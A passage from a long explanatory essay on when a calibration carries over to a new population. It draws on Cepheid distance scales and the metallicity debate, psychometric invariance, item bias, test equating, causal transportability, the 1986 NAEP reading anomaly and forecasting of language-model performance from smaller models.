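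Blaauw and Morgan's result supports Baade's version. Their better measurement of the nearby Cepheids moved the zero point by 1.4 magnitudes, so astronomers had mismeasured the calibration stars. If the nearby Cepheids really had been 1.5 magnitudes fainter than Andromeda's, the new measurement would have confirmed the old zero point.

Shapley's false link did separate damage. If Hertzsprung's zero point had been correct, Hubble's distance to Andromeda would have been correct even with the false link, but the globular clusters of the Milky Way would have come out at twice their true distance. Without the link, the wrong zero point would still have put Andromeda at half its true distance, but astronomers could not have taken successful tests of cluster-type variables as evidence that the zero point for classical Cepheids was sound.

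Metal content cannot account for the error either. Astronomers call every element heavier than helium a metal, and most recent studies find that a tenfold increase in metals makes a classical Cepheid about 0.2 magnitudes brighter at a given period. At that rate, an error of 1.5 magnitudes would require 7.5 tenfold increases, or a factor of about 30 million. Even at 0.5 magnitudes per tenfold increase, close to the largest recent estimates, it would take a factor of 1,000, but metal content varies across Andromeda's disc by a factor of only about five.

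Population II Cepheids, which astronomers now call type II Cepheids, do contain less metal than classical Cepheids. *Cepheid Metallicity in the Leavitt Law (C-MetaLL) survey* (2026) calls them metal-poor variables. But the two types are also at different stages of their evolution. ESA's *Gaia Data Release 4* describes classical Cepheids as young, massive stars of the Milky Way's disc, and type II Cepheids as older, less massive stars, mostly in the halo around it.

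A rough calculation shows that a difference in mass alone could explain the 1.5-magnitude difference in brightness between the two types of Cepheid. A star's pulsation period depends mainly on its average density, so two stars with the same period have about the same density. The radius then varies as the cube root of the mass, and the surface area as the mass to the power 2/3. If the surface temperatures are equal, the light output is proportional to the area. A difference of 1.5 magnitudes is a factor of four in light, which corresponds to a factor of eight in mass. This is realistic, because classical Cepheids have several times the Sun's mass and type II Cepheids have only about half the Sun's mass. Madore and Freedman warn that such shortcuts leave out real variation in mass and temperature among Cepheids, so the calculation gives only the scale of the effect.

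In a 1955 lecture on the discovery, Baade argued from the different physical states of the two populations and never mentioned metals. His test worked without any theory of what caused the difference.

### The modern metallicity correction

Metallicity does affect classical Cepheids, and astronomers now allow for it with an extra term in the period-luminosity relation:

M = α(log₁₀ P − 1) + β + γ[Fe/H]

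Here α is the slope, β is the zero point for a period of ten days, [Fe/H] is the logarithm of the star's iron-to-hydrogen ratio relative to the Sun's, and γ is the change in magnitude per dex of [Fe/H]. A negative γ means that Cepheids with more metal are brighter. Astronomers who applied a metal-poor calibration to metal-rich Cepheids without correcting for such an effect would underestimate the stars' distances, as *Two New Tests of the Metallicity Sensitivity of the Cepheid Period-Luminosity Relation* (2011) explains.

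Freedman and Madore give physical reasons to expect such a term. Metals make a star's interior more opaque, which can change its temperature, radius and luminosity. Metals in the atmosphere also absorb light at some wavelengths, and the star emits more at others. Freedman and Madore made the first direct test in 1990 by comparing Cepheids at three distances from the centre of Andromeda. They found γ = −0.2 ± 0.2, which was consistent with no effect. Later estimates have ranged from about −0.5 to 0.

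Breuval, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Converging on the Cepheid Metallicity Dependence*, argue that most of the field now agrees on about −0.2, give or take 0.1. Their calculation from infrared magnitudes shows how small the quantities are. Cepheids in star clusters of the Milky Way give β = −5.874, and those in the Large Magellanic Cloud give −5.787. Their average metallicities are +0.146 and −0.407. Therefore

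γ = (−5.874 + 5.787) / (0.146 + 0.407) ≈ −0.16 magnitudes per dex

Barry Madore and Wendy Freedman concluded in 2025 that γ was consistent with zero. *Chicago-Carnegie Hubble Program (CCHP) A Multi-Wavelength Search for the Effects of Metallicity* (2025) summarises their five tests. In one, they compared Cepheid distances for more than two dozen galaxies, spanning a hundredfold range of metal content, with distances derived from the brightest red giants, and found no significant trend with metal content. In another, they used the Milky Way's Cepheids to predict the distance to the Large Magellanic Cloud, and the result allowed no significant metallicity term.

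Much of this disagreement comes from another zero point. Both sides use parallaxes from the European satellite Gaia, which are small yearly shifts in stars' positions that give their distances by geometry. Gaia's raw parallaxes have a small bias, which its own team corrects by adding around 20 millionths of an arcsecond. Madore and Freedman instead subtracted 0.26 magnitudes from every distance modulus, partly to bring Gaia into line with older Hubble Space Telescope parallaxes of ten Cepheids. This is equivalent to multiplying each parallax by 1.127. With their distances, β for the Milky Way clusters becomes −5.823, and γ shrinks to −0.06 ± 0.05. A shift of 0.05 magnitudes, about 2% in distance, accounts for most of the difference between the two results.

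Breuval and colleagues tested the multiplication on objects much nearer and much farther than the Cepheids. Several independent methods put the Pleiades, a nearby star cluster, at about 135 parsecs, but the multiplied parallaxes put it at 120. Quasars are so distant that their true parallaxes are effectively zero, but Gaia's raw values for them are slightly negative. The team's correction brings these values to zero, while multiplication makes them more negative. These results are strong evidence that the bias in Gaia's parallaxes is not multiplicative, although Madore and Freedman had not proposed using their correction beyond their own sample.

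The comparison between the two Magellanic Clouds also depends on which stars are used. With all 85 Cepheids in the Small Cloud, Breuval and colleagues obtained γ = +0.008 ± 0.037, in agreement with Madore and Freedman. But the Small Cloud is stretched along the line of sight, so its Cepheids lie at different distances. When the team kept only the 21 near its centre and corrected for its shape, γ became −0.302 ± 0.086. An earlier analysis, *Small Magellanic Cloud Cepheids Observed with the Hubble Space Telescope* (2024), combined both Clouds with the Milky Way and found −0.264 ± 0.058. That paper also questions the comparison with red giants, because their brightness may depend on metallicity and because young Cepheids in a metal-poor galaxy may contain more metal than the galaxy's average.

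Ripepi, Trentin and colleagues (2025), in *Cepheid Metallicity in the Leavitt Law (C-MetaLL) survey*, found a larger effect in 275 Milky Way Cepheids with metallicities from −1.3 to +0.3, with γ about −0.5 in visible light and −0.4 in the near infrared. When they kept only the brighter stars, or those with metallicities between −0.7 and +0.2, the result agreed with the smaller published values. Metallicity may therefore matter more in very metal-poor stars, and a single straight line may not fit the whole range. The most metal-poor stars are also the farthest away and have the least precise parallaxes, so the sample is not yet enough to settle this.

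Two more papers supported a small effect in 2026. Madore and Freedman compared Milky Way Cepheids at several wavelengths and found that a star too bright for its period at one wavelength was too bright by about the same amount at the others. They attributed these offsets to parallax errors and found no significant correlation with metallicity between −0.2 and +0.5. Over that narrow range, a γ of −0.2 would make the most metal-rich star only 0.14 magnitudes brighter than the most metal-poor, while the uncorrected magnitudes scatter by roughly 0.2. A metallicity effect of equal size at every wavelength would also look like a parallax error, so it would be hard to detect in these data.

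Majaess (2026), in *Evaluating Cepheid Metallicity Effect Determinations via IC1613 and Gaia-independent Parallaxes*, calibrated Cepheids with 18 Hubble Space Telescope parallaxes instead of Gaia's. He applied the calibration to IC 1613, a small galaxy whose young stars have about 0.93 dex less metal than the Milky Way's Cepheids. Without a metallicity term, the galaxy's distance modulus was 24.39. A γ of −0.25 gave 24.16, and −0.50 gave 23.93. Other kinds of star put the galaxy at 24.36 to 24.45, so Majaess obtained γ = −0.01 ± 0.08. This counts against a term as large as −0.5 if the comparison distances are right. It is weaker evidence that γ is zero, because some of his parallaxes come from the older set that Breuval and colleagues consider too imprecise.

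Majaess denies that astronomers have reached a consensus, and *Cepheid-based Distances to NGC 4303 and NGC 1068* (2026) describes the question as "hotly debated". The failure of the multiplicative correction and the results from the centre of the Small Cloud favour a negative term, probably around −0.2 for stars with roughly solar metallicity. Gaia's fourth catalogue came out on 2 December 2026 with 66 months of observations, according to CNRS's *Gaia DR4* (2026). It may show which parallaxes are wrong.

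The outcome will have little effect on the Hubble constant. To measure the constant, astronomers calibrate Cepheids in a few galaxies with geometric distances, use them to calibrate exploding stars called type Ia supernovae in other galaxies, and then observe similar supernovae much farther away. In 2001 the Hubble Space Telescope's main distance project calibrated its Cepheids only in the Large Magellanic Cloud, which has less metal than the supernova galaxies. Ignoring metallicity then would have raised the constant by about 4%, or 3 kilometres per second per megaparsec. Astronomers now also use the Milky Way and the galaxy NGC 4258, whose Cepheids are closer in metallicity to those in the supernova galaxies, so an error in γ largely cancels.

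The dispute attracts attention because the local value of 73.50 conflicts with the 67.19 ± 0.38 that cosmologists infer from the afterglow of the early universe. Li and colleagues put the gap at about seven times the combined uncertainty. Madore and Freedman's treatment of the parallaxes would widen it by shortening distances in the Milky Way, which would raise the local value from about 73 to 74.3. Ripepi and colleagues, who favour a large metallicity term, accept that metallicity alone cannot explain the gap.

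## When a calibration carries over and when it does not

Whether a calibration holds for a new population depends on how strongly the hidden property affects the reading and on how far the two populations differ in it. A simple model makes this exact:

reading = a + b × quantity + c × hidden property

The constant a fixes the zero point, b is the change in the reading per unit of the quantity, and c is the change per unit of the hidden property. Real readings also contain random error, which averages out over many cases.

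The people who set the scale know the quantity for every member of the calibration population, but they do not record the hidden property. Suppose that it averages h₁ in that population and is unrelated to the quantity. Apart from random error, the line they fit is

reading = (a + c h₁) + b × quantity

The effect of the hidden property has gone into the constant. Users of the scale then solve this line for the quantity:

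estimate = (reading − a − c h₁) / b

In the target population the hidden property averages h₂, so the average reading is a + b × (average quantity) + c h₂. Putting that reading into the estimate and subtracting the true average leaves

bias = c (h₂ − h₁) / b

For the pulse oximeter, R falls with higher blood oxygen and with darker skin, so b and c are both negative. The bias is therefore positive for patients whose skin is darker than the calibration group's.

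A difference between populations causes no error if c is zero, and little error if c is small. For example, the range of metal content across Andromeda's disc changes a Cepheid's brightness by only about 0.14 magnitudes, which changes the inferred distance by about 7%.

More data from the calibration population cannot reveal the bias. Quadrupling the number of cases halves the random error in the fitted constant, but the constant still converges to a + c h₁, and the data do not include h₂. Fitting the line on half the cases and testing it on the other half cannot reveal the bias either, because both halves have the same average h₁. If the hidden property varies within the calibration population, it adds scatter around the line, and anyone who records the property can estimate c. But they would still need to know h₂ to correct the bias.

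The formula assumes that the known values are correct. Hertzsprung's were wrong because he misjudged the distances to his calibration stars. Such an error passes into every later estimate, even when the two populations are identical.

### Zero point, unit and meaning

The damage also depends on how the hidden property is spread through the target population. Take an invented test on which

score = 20 + 5 × skill + 10 × practice

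where practice means familiarity with this kind of test. The testers calibrate it on pupils with no practice, so they estimate skill as (score − 20) / 5. For any other pupil the estimate equals the true skill plus twice the practice. The table gives the estimates for three pupils in each of four groups.

| True skill | No practice (calibration group) | Practice of 1 for everyone | Practice rises with skill (0.5, 1, 1.5) | Practice falls with skill (3, 1.5, 0) |
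|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 6 |

When everyone has a practice level of 1, the zero point shifts by 2. Differences survive, since the pupils still come out 2 apart, but ratios do not: the best pupil has three times the skill of the weakest and appears to have only twice as much. (Cepheid distances kept their ratios only because magnitudes are logarithmic.)

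When practice rises with skill, the unit changes. The pupils stay in the same order, but each step of 2 looks like a step of 3. If the three rows showed one pupil in three successive years, the testers would overestimate the yearly progress by 50%.

When more skilled pupils practice less, the score comes to track mostly practice, so the estimates rank the pupils in reverse order of skill.

Conclusions that still hold after a shifted zero point or a changed unit hold only within the target population. A pupil of skill 4 with a practice level of 1 gets the same estimate as an unpractised pupil of skill 6, and passes a threshold of 5 that an unpractised pupil of skill 4 would fail. Even the mildest of these errors can therefore put members of different populations in the wrong order.

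Many mental tests have never had a secure unit. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, who published an early intelligence test in 1905, admitted that it ranked children and did not measure intelligence the way one measures length, but they treated the ranking as a measure for practical purposes. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, presents their remark alongside the types of scale that the psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished in 1946. On an ordinal scale only the order is meaningful, so by Stevens's rules people may compare medians but not means. An interval scale also has equal steps, which are required for any claim that something is improving faster than before. Evidence that a test ranks people correctly does not show that its steps are equal.

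### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have long needed to know whether a test works alike for men and women, or for speakers of different languages. They call the condition measurement invariance, and Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, defines it as

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

Here x is the score, w is the quantity that the test should measure, v is the group, and F is the probability distribution of the scores. Among people with the same w, the scores must have the same distribution in every group. In the model above, this holds if c is zero or if the hidden property has the same distribution in both groups at every value of w.

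The definition covers the whole distribution of scores as well as the average. Meredith also gives a weaker version that requires only equal means and variances. He keeps the requirement of equal variances because people with equal qualifications would otherwise have different chances of selection. Suppose two groups have the same true ability, just below a pass mark, and the same average score. The group whose scores vary more will have more people above the mark.

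When people take several tests, researchers can check some of this by factor analysis, which explains the scores by a few shared abilities. Each test then has its own intercept and slope, which correspond to a and b. Meredith calls invariance "strong" when the groups have the same intercepts and slopes and all average differences between them come from the shared abilities, and "strict" when the unexplained variances are equal too. *Position* (2025), a paper against evaluating AI with human tests, describes a weaker condition, metric invariance, in which only the slopes have to match, so the unit carries over but the zero point may not.

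Meredith tried this on the scores of 86 women and 71 men on twelve mental tests. The model fitted well only when he allowed sex differences on some tests beyond those explained by the shared abilities. He attributed one of these differences, on a test of information, to the men's better education. Whether such a difference is a bias cannot be determined from the scores. If the test is supposed to measure general ability, education is a hidden property that inflates the men's results, but if it is supposed to measure knowledge, the men may just know more. Meredith concluded that real differences specific to one test may be indistinguishable from a constant bias in it, and that nobody can conclusively establish invariance in practice.

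High agreement among a test's questions does not establish invariance. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes giving a human personality questionnaire to three language models. The models tended to agree with statements and also with their opposites, and their answers did not group into the five traits that organise human answers. The usual measure of internal consistency could still be high. Figures from *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, suggest that a habit of agreeing produced much of this consistency. Consistency was 0.85 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect, on questionnaires in which agreeing always counts towards the trait, but around zero or below on those that balance each kind of statement with its opposite.

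Christian Welzel, who created an index of "emancipative values" for comparing societies, rejects the requirement that comparisons have strict invariance. According to a later analysis, his index fails this requirement across cultural zones. The bias formula partly supports his position, because a failure of invariance can be too small to matter for a given comparison, but someone has to estimate how large the failure is.

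### Differential item functioning

Invariance can also fail for individual items. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when people of equal ability in two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. A difference in the groups' overall success rates is not DIF, since one group may be more able. DIF is uniform if one group's advantage on the item, measured in log-odds, is the same at every level of ability, and non-uniform if the advantage changes with ability.

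To find DIF, testers have to compare people of equal ability, but they estimate ability from the same items. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, show what this circularity does. In the simplest model of item response theory, the statistical method that places people and questions on one scale,

log-odds of a correct answer = ability + easiness of the item + δ

where δ is the extra easiness of the item for the second group. Now raise the ability of everyone in the second group by 0.8 and lower every δ by 0.8. The sum does not change, so the model predicts exactly the same answers. A group that is more able and a test that is easier for that group look identical in the data. Unlimited answers from both populations would not separate them.

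Testers usually break the tie with an anchor, an item they assume works alike in both groups. Wallin and Huang imagine five items whose true values of δ are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, so the last two are easier for the second group. If testers anchor on the fifth item, they set its δ to zero, and the five values become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0. The three sound items now look biased against the second group, and the faulty anchor looks sound. The group's estimated average ability is also 0.8 too high, enough to multiply the odds of a correct answer on a sound item by about 2.2.

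Some methods need no chosen anchor because they assume that most items are sound. In this example, a tester can choose the shift that minimizes the sum of the absolute values of δ, which sets their median to zero and recovers the truth. But if three of the five items had become easier for the second group, the true median would no longer be zero and the method would pick the wrong origin. The data do not show which situation holds. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, looked for DIF in translated benchmarks taken by about 100 language models, and anchored each language on its most stable questions. This let them trace instability to particular questions, but the anchoring would have hidden any change common to all the questions.

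The data do show how item difficulties shift relative to each other. Bechger and Maris based a test for differential item functioning (DIF) on this, using the relative difficulty of pairs of items. Adding the same amount to every difficulty δ does not change the differences between them, so a change in the gap between two items is real whichever anchor is used. However, it does not show which of the two items changed. Similarly, Baade's plates of Andromeda showed a discrepancy between his two kinds of star, but not which kind had been miscalibrated.

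### Requirements for linking two tests

Testing organisations regularly produce new versions of an examination and have to report the results on the old scale. The strongest form of linking is equating, after which a score on either version can stand in for the other. Moses lists six requirements for it:

- Both versions measure the same thing.
- Candidates take them under the same conditions.
- Both are highly reliable, and equally so.
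- A candidate of any given ability has no reason to prefer one version.
- The conversion comes out the same in every subgroup.
- The conversion from old to new is the exact reverse of the conversion from new to old.

The last requirement rules out ordinary statistical prediction. If two tests have a correlation of 0.8, the best prediction for someone two standard deviations above the mean on the first is 1.6 standard deviations above the mean on the second. The prediction pulls scores towards the average of the population that supplied the data. For a more able population, that is the wrong average, even if the tests themselves work well there.

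Often one group takes the old version of the test, another takes the new one, and both answer a shared set of anchor questions. The testers use the anchor questions to estimate how much the groups differ in ability, and attribute the rest of the difference in scores to the versions. They have to make an assumption about how each group would have done on the version it never took, and they cannot check it with the same data. Shapley's link had this design, with the long-period variables in globular clusters as the anchor.

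Of the six requirements, agreement between subgroups gives the most useful warning when it fails. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, point out that when two tests cannot properly be equated, the link between them may differ between populations. Testers can therefore compute the link separately for several subgroups and compare the results. Agreement is encouraging, but only for the subgroups they had the data to compare. Moses describes the six requirements as aspirations that real tests are unlikely to meet perfectly, and some critics have called them vague or impossible.

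### Transportability

The requirements for equating assume that the populations do not differ in any way that matters. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, ask what researchers can still conclude when the populations do differ. They call a finding transportable if researchers can work out its value in a new population from experiments in the old one and observations of the new one.

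Suppose that an experiment in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment at each age, and that the people of New York are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, researchers can reweight the results by New York's ages:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The left side is the probability of outcome y in New York if doctors give treatment x. The star marks New York, and the sum runs over all ages z. In an invented example, the treatment raises recovery by 10 percentage points in the young and 20 in the old. The average effect is then 15 points in Los Angeles, where half the people are young and half are old, and 17 points in New York, where 30% are young and 70% are old.

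Now suppose that nobody recorded age, and that z is a score for language skill, which is related to age but has no effect on the treatment. The scores differ between the cities. If New Yorkers learn the language earlier but are no older, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged. If their scores differ because they are older, the result needs to be adjusted. Both explanations fit the same data, so choosing between them requires knowing why the populations differ.

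Pearl and Bareinboim record this knowledge in a "selection diagram". Arrows show which variables affect which, and an extra marker points to each variable whose causes may differ between the populations. A variable without a marker is assumed to have the same causes in both, and a result can carry over only because of such assumptions. If every variable has a marker, nothing carries over and the researchers must start again in the new population.

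The same reasoning applies to a calibration in which the quantity and the hidden property both affect the reading. If the populations differ only in the quantity, the calibrated line still holds, at least over the range where someone has checked it. If they differ in the hidden property, users who know c and have measured that property in both populations can subtract c (h₂ − h₁) / b from their estimates. The metallicity term for Cepheids is a correction of this kind. If the process that turns the quantity into a reading has changed, b and c may no longer apply, and the scale needs recalibrating in the target population.

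Using a measure can also change the population. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, a trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease, and manufacturers then start selling products that lower cholesterol directly. A given cholesterol level may then have different causes than before. The old results can still be used, but only if researchers know which part of the process has changed and measure that part again.

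Researchers often avoid stating their assumptions about how populations differ. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that they "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because a list of possible problems looks prudent while an explicit assumption invites criticism. Their method marks possible differences on a diagram, so the researcher must know, at least roughly, where the populations may differ. If nobody has thought of a property, it won't be on the diagram, and researchers will have to find any bias it causes in some other way.

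### Checks that can detect a bias

The US national reading test of 1986 illustrates three such checks. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests about 100,000 pupils aged 9, 13 and 17. Between 1984 and 1986, the reading scores of 9- and 17-year-olds fell so steeply that NAEP's director called the figures "unbelievable", as Rothman (1988) reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*. The 13-year-olds' scores looked normal.

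Officials first had to decide whether to investigate the discrepancy. Noticing one takes almost no effort, but investigating it can take a lot, and NAEP held back its report for more than five months. The check also misses any error that gives a plausible answer. A panel of experts later suspected that the 1984 scores had been unusually high, but those scores had not seemed suspicious at the time. The opposite risk is explaining away a true result. Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, describes the dissent of panel member Jeanne Chall, a reading researcher who thought the decline was real and blamed changes in teaching. The panel's chairman also warned that a test is of little use if people look for other explanations whenever its results surprise them.

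The officials also asked test publishers and state authorities whether scores on other reading tests had fallen, and none had. Checking against a second method like this takes little work if somebody already runs one, and much more if it must be built. The check helps only if the second method does not share the suspect assumption. Two methods with the same c/b have the same bias, so they agree no matter how wrong they are. Similarly, Wilson's use of galactic rotation to test the Cepheid zero point was weak because one of its constants came from the curve under test. Even an independent method may be too imprecise to detect a moderate bias, and a disagreement does not by itself show which method is wrong.

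NAEP's staff ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control, but they had also changed the design of the test. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) concluded in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* that the effect of those changes could not be estimated from existing data. So in 1988 NAEP gave the 1984 and 1986 versions of the test side by side. Rothman (1990), in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, reported the finding that the decline had probably come from asking the old questions in a new context. The answer took two years and an extra round of testing. Even then the results were "not fully understood", and NAEP again left the 1986 scores out of its report on trends.

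A side-by-side comparison can give two tests to one population, as NAEP did, or use one instrument on two populations, as in the Andromeda test, where both kinds of star were at the same distance. The second version detects a hidden property directly, but it requires cases in which the quantity is known to be equal, and these may be out of reach, as they were for Baade until he had a new telescope. Comparing two tests is easier, but people who take both may get tired or learn from the first, so testers have to vary the order. Randomly assigning each person to one test avoids this but requires larger samples. Neither arrangement shows how a test would work in a population that took no part.

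## Predicting large models from small ones

During pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in its training text. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Loss falls smoothly as models get larger and train on more text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, write the most widely used formula for this as

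L = ε + ζ / p^ι + η / d^κ

Here p is the number of parameters and d is the number of training tokens. The constant ε is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited data.

Researchers train a set of small models with different values of p and d, record each model's loss, and find the five constants that best fit the formula to the results. They then predict a large model's loss by inserting its p and d. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total computation, c, is about 6pd. If developers divide c between parameters and data to minimize loss, the loss above ε shrinks in proportion to c raised to the power −ικ/(ι + κ).

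Suppose that ε is 1.7 and both exponents are 0.3. A hundred times more computation allows ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which reduces each of the last two terms by a factor of 10^0.3, or about 2. A model with a loss of 2.5 is 0.8 above ε, so successive hundredfold increases in computation would bring the loss to 2.1, then 1.9, then 1.8.

### Forecasts of loss

The formula has a weakness that Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, set out to fix. It uses the same η and κ for every model size, which means that extra text reduces the loss of a large model at the same rate as that of a small one. They trained about 1,000 models, at a cost of roughly 3 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, and found that the rate depends on size. The older formula therefore fits models in the middle of the size range well and the smallest and largest ones badly. Their own formula,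 Farseer, is

L = U(p) + B(p) / d^A(p)

where U, B and A are fitted functions of model size. They tested both formulas on six models outside the set used for the fit. Farseer's average error was 0.50%, and the older formula's was 2.68%. For the largest test model, which had 25.1 billion parameters, Farseer was wrong by 0.47%.

Farseer's forecasts improved as the fitted models approached the target in size. Its error for models with 6.4 billion parameters was 0.60% when the largest fitted model had 1.9 billion parameters, and 0.06% when the fit included models of up to 5.4 billion.

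Delphi, a series of open models from the Marin project, provides a second success that is harder to attribute to hindsight, because its developers registered a forecast for the largest model in advance. That model has 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ FLOP to train. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the forecast used 300 times less computation than the training run and came within 0.2% of the final loss.

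These percentages make the forecasts look somewhat better than they are, because most of a large model's loss is the floor, which no model can get below. In the example above, an error of 0.5% on a loss of 1.9 is about 0.01, which is 5% of the 0.2 that a larger model could still remove. The forecasts are still accurate, and they are the best evidence that a calibration on small models can carry over to larger ones.

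### From loss to task scores

Forecasts of ability need a second curve, which turns loss into a score on a task, as in Bhagia and colleagues' two-step ladder. In the best case, the score follows

score = a × e^(cx) + b

where x is the loss and a, b and c are fitted constants. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this happens. They went back to 46 tasks that another group had used in a 2024 study, and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or scattered too much to reveal one.

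The 39% figure depends on how the 2024 group ran its experiments. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second group's study, and some behaved differently there. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, went up and down in the first study, which offered fewer answer choices, and followed a clean curve in the second. The second group's models showed no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but only because their losses were too similar to reveal one. Lourie and colleagues (2025) limit their conclusion to current practice and allow that better techniques may make more tasks predictable.

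Other results are more encouraging. Heineman and colleagues used a series of smaller models to forecast the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model, and on several benchmarks came within about 2–3% of the true score. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns how scores develop by training on many past runs, instead of assuming a formula. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a conventional S-shaped curve, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data.

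Part of the remaining error comes from the benchmarks, because a model's score fluctuates even late in training. Heineman and colleagues found that on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the scores of one-billion-parameter models varied by 1.7 percentage points over the last 30 saved copies, or checkpoints. A forecast that comes closer than this to the final score does so by luck. Across 30 benchmarks, those with noisier scores tended to have larger forecasting errors.

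### The limit of two orders of magnitude

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, measured how far ahead such forecasts remain useful. They used Pythia, a family of eight open models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and gave each model 128 school mathematics problems from a benchmark called GSM8K. The models had to write out solutions, which is closer to real use than choosing among given answers. The researchers fitted

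−log(pass rate) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α

where C is training computation and the pass rate is the chance that a model solves a problem within a set number of attempts. They then pretended not to know the result for the largest model, Pythia-12B, and forecast it from cheaper models. Such a test is called a backtest.

The forecasts were useful only if the fit included models that used at least about a hundredth of Pythia-12B's compute, or about a thirtieth when models had 10,000 attempts per problem. Fits that relied on smaller models gave large errors and unstable constants. When the fit included models above the limit, the error settled at around 10% of the logarithm of the success rate, with either one or 100 attempts per problem. For a model that solves 3% of problems, an error of that size would put the forecast anywhere between about 2% and 4%.

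Schaeffer and colleagues also tried a law based on the probability that a model assigns to a correct reference solution. Its constants hardly changed when they fitted it on models trained with up to five orders of magnitude less compute than the target, but its forecasts were only about as accurate as those of the other laws. To use this law before training a large model, a developer would also have to forecast the probability that the model will assign to the reference solutions.

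Staying within the limit takes a lot of computation at the frontier. A hundredth of the computation used to train Grok 4 is about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or half the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. But the limit was observed in one family of models on one benchmark, and it does not hold everywhere. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's scores from models trained with as little as a thousandth of its computation. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the smaller models already had some success on those tasks.

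The tasks in this research also tend to be easier than those that matter for frontier models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that earlier task-scaling methods had not been tried on graduate-level science or olympiad programming.

### The emergence debate

Forecasting a large model's performance on a task is hardest when every small model fails at it. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to what they called emergent abilities, where models score no better than chance up to some size and then improve quickly. If such jumps were common and unpredictable, developers could not use small models to rule out a dangerous ability in a large one.

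In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers graded the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, it scores 0.1%. At 80% per token it scores 11%, and at 95% it scores 60%. Accuracy on each token improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Measuring the probability of each correct token instead would show the steady improvement.

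This explains some cases of emergence but not others. Snell and colleagues scored two standard multiple-choice benchmarks by the probability of the correct answer and still found that performance stayed flat and then rose. They also point out that people often care about success on the whole task, however the underlying skill improves. For example, a program that is nearly right may still not run. Researchers now spend less effort on whether the jumps are real and more on finding some signal in models that score at chance.

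### Forecasting abilities that small models lack

One way to get a signal is to fine-tune the small models, which means training them further on examples of the task. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuned models begin to succeed at a higher loss, and so at an earlier stage of development, than models that see only a few examples in the prompt. More fine-tuning data moves the starting point earlier still. They describe the score as flat until the loss L drops below a point E, after which it rises in a straight line:

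score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

The point E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D, through E = k (log D)^α + C. Snell and colleagues fine-tune weak models on different amounts of data, fit both formulas together, then reduce D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks with the open OpenLLaMA models. They fitted it on checkpoints of the three-billion-parameter model, which scored at or near chance, and checked it against the models with 7 and 13 billion. All four forecasts fell within 0.1 of the true loss, but the method had a short range. On two benchmarks it worked from models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed to score above chance, and on the other two from models with about half. The team also forecast that Meta's Llama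 2 series would begin to solve difficult programming problems at about 325 billion parameters. Nobody could check this because the largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion.

In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (November 2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues report a method that extrapolates much further. They make a benchmark easier by degrees, so that even weak models solve some of it. For example, they show the model part of a worked solution or let a stronger model influence its choice of each word. They then fit one S-shaped surface to the scores of all the small models at all levels of help. The forecast for a large model is the height of this surface at that model's size and zero help.

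They tested this on the Delphi models, the smaller of which solve at most 2% of GSM8K problems. With the help of a stronger model, they fitted the surface to models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, then forecast the score of a model trained with 10²³ FLOP, a thousand times as much. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual score, 25.9%. A standard scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points. Over a wider set of models and harder benchmarks, hints that revealed part of a solution cut the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

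So the limit of two orders of magnitude applies to a particular method, not to language models in general. But van Adrichem and colleagues made their forecast after the large model existed, and Delphi was the only family they studied that was built as a series for this purpose. They also needed several training runs of most of the smaller models, because with a single run at each size the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

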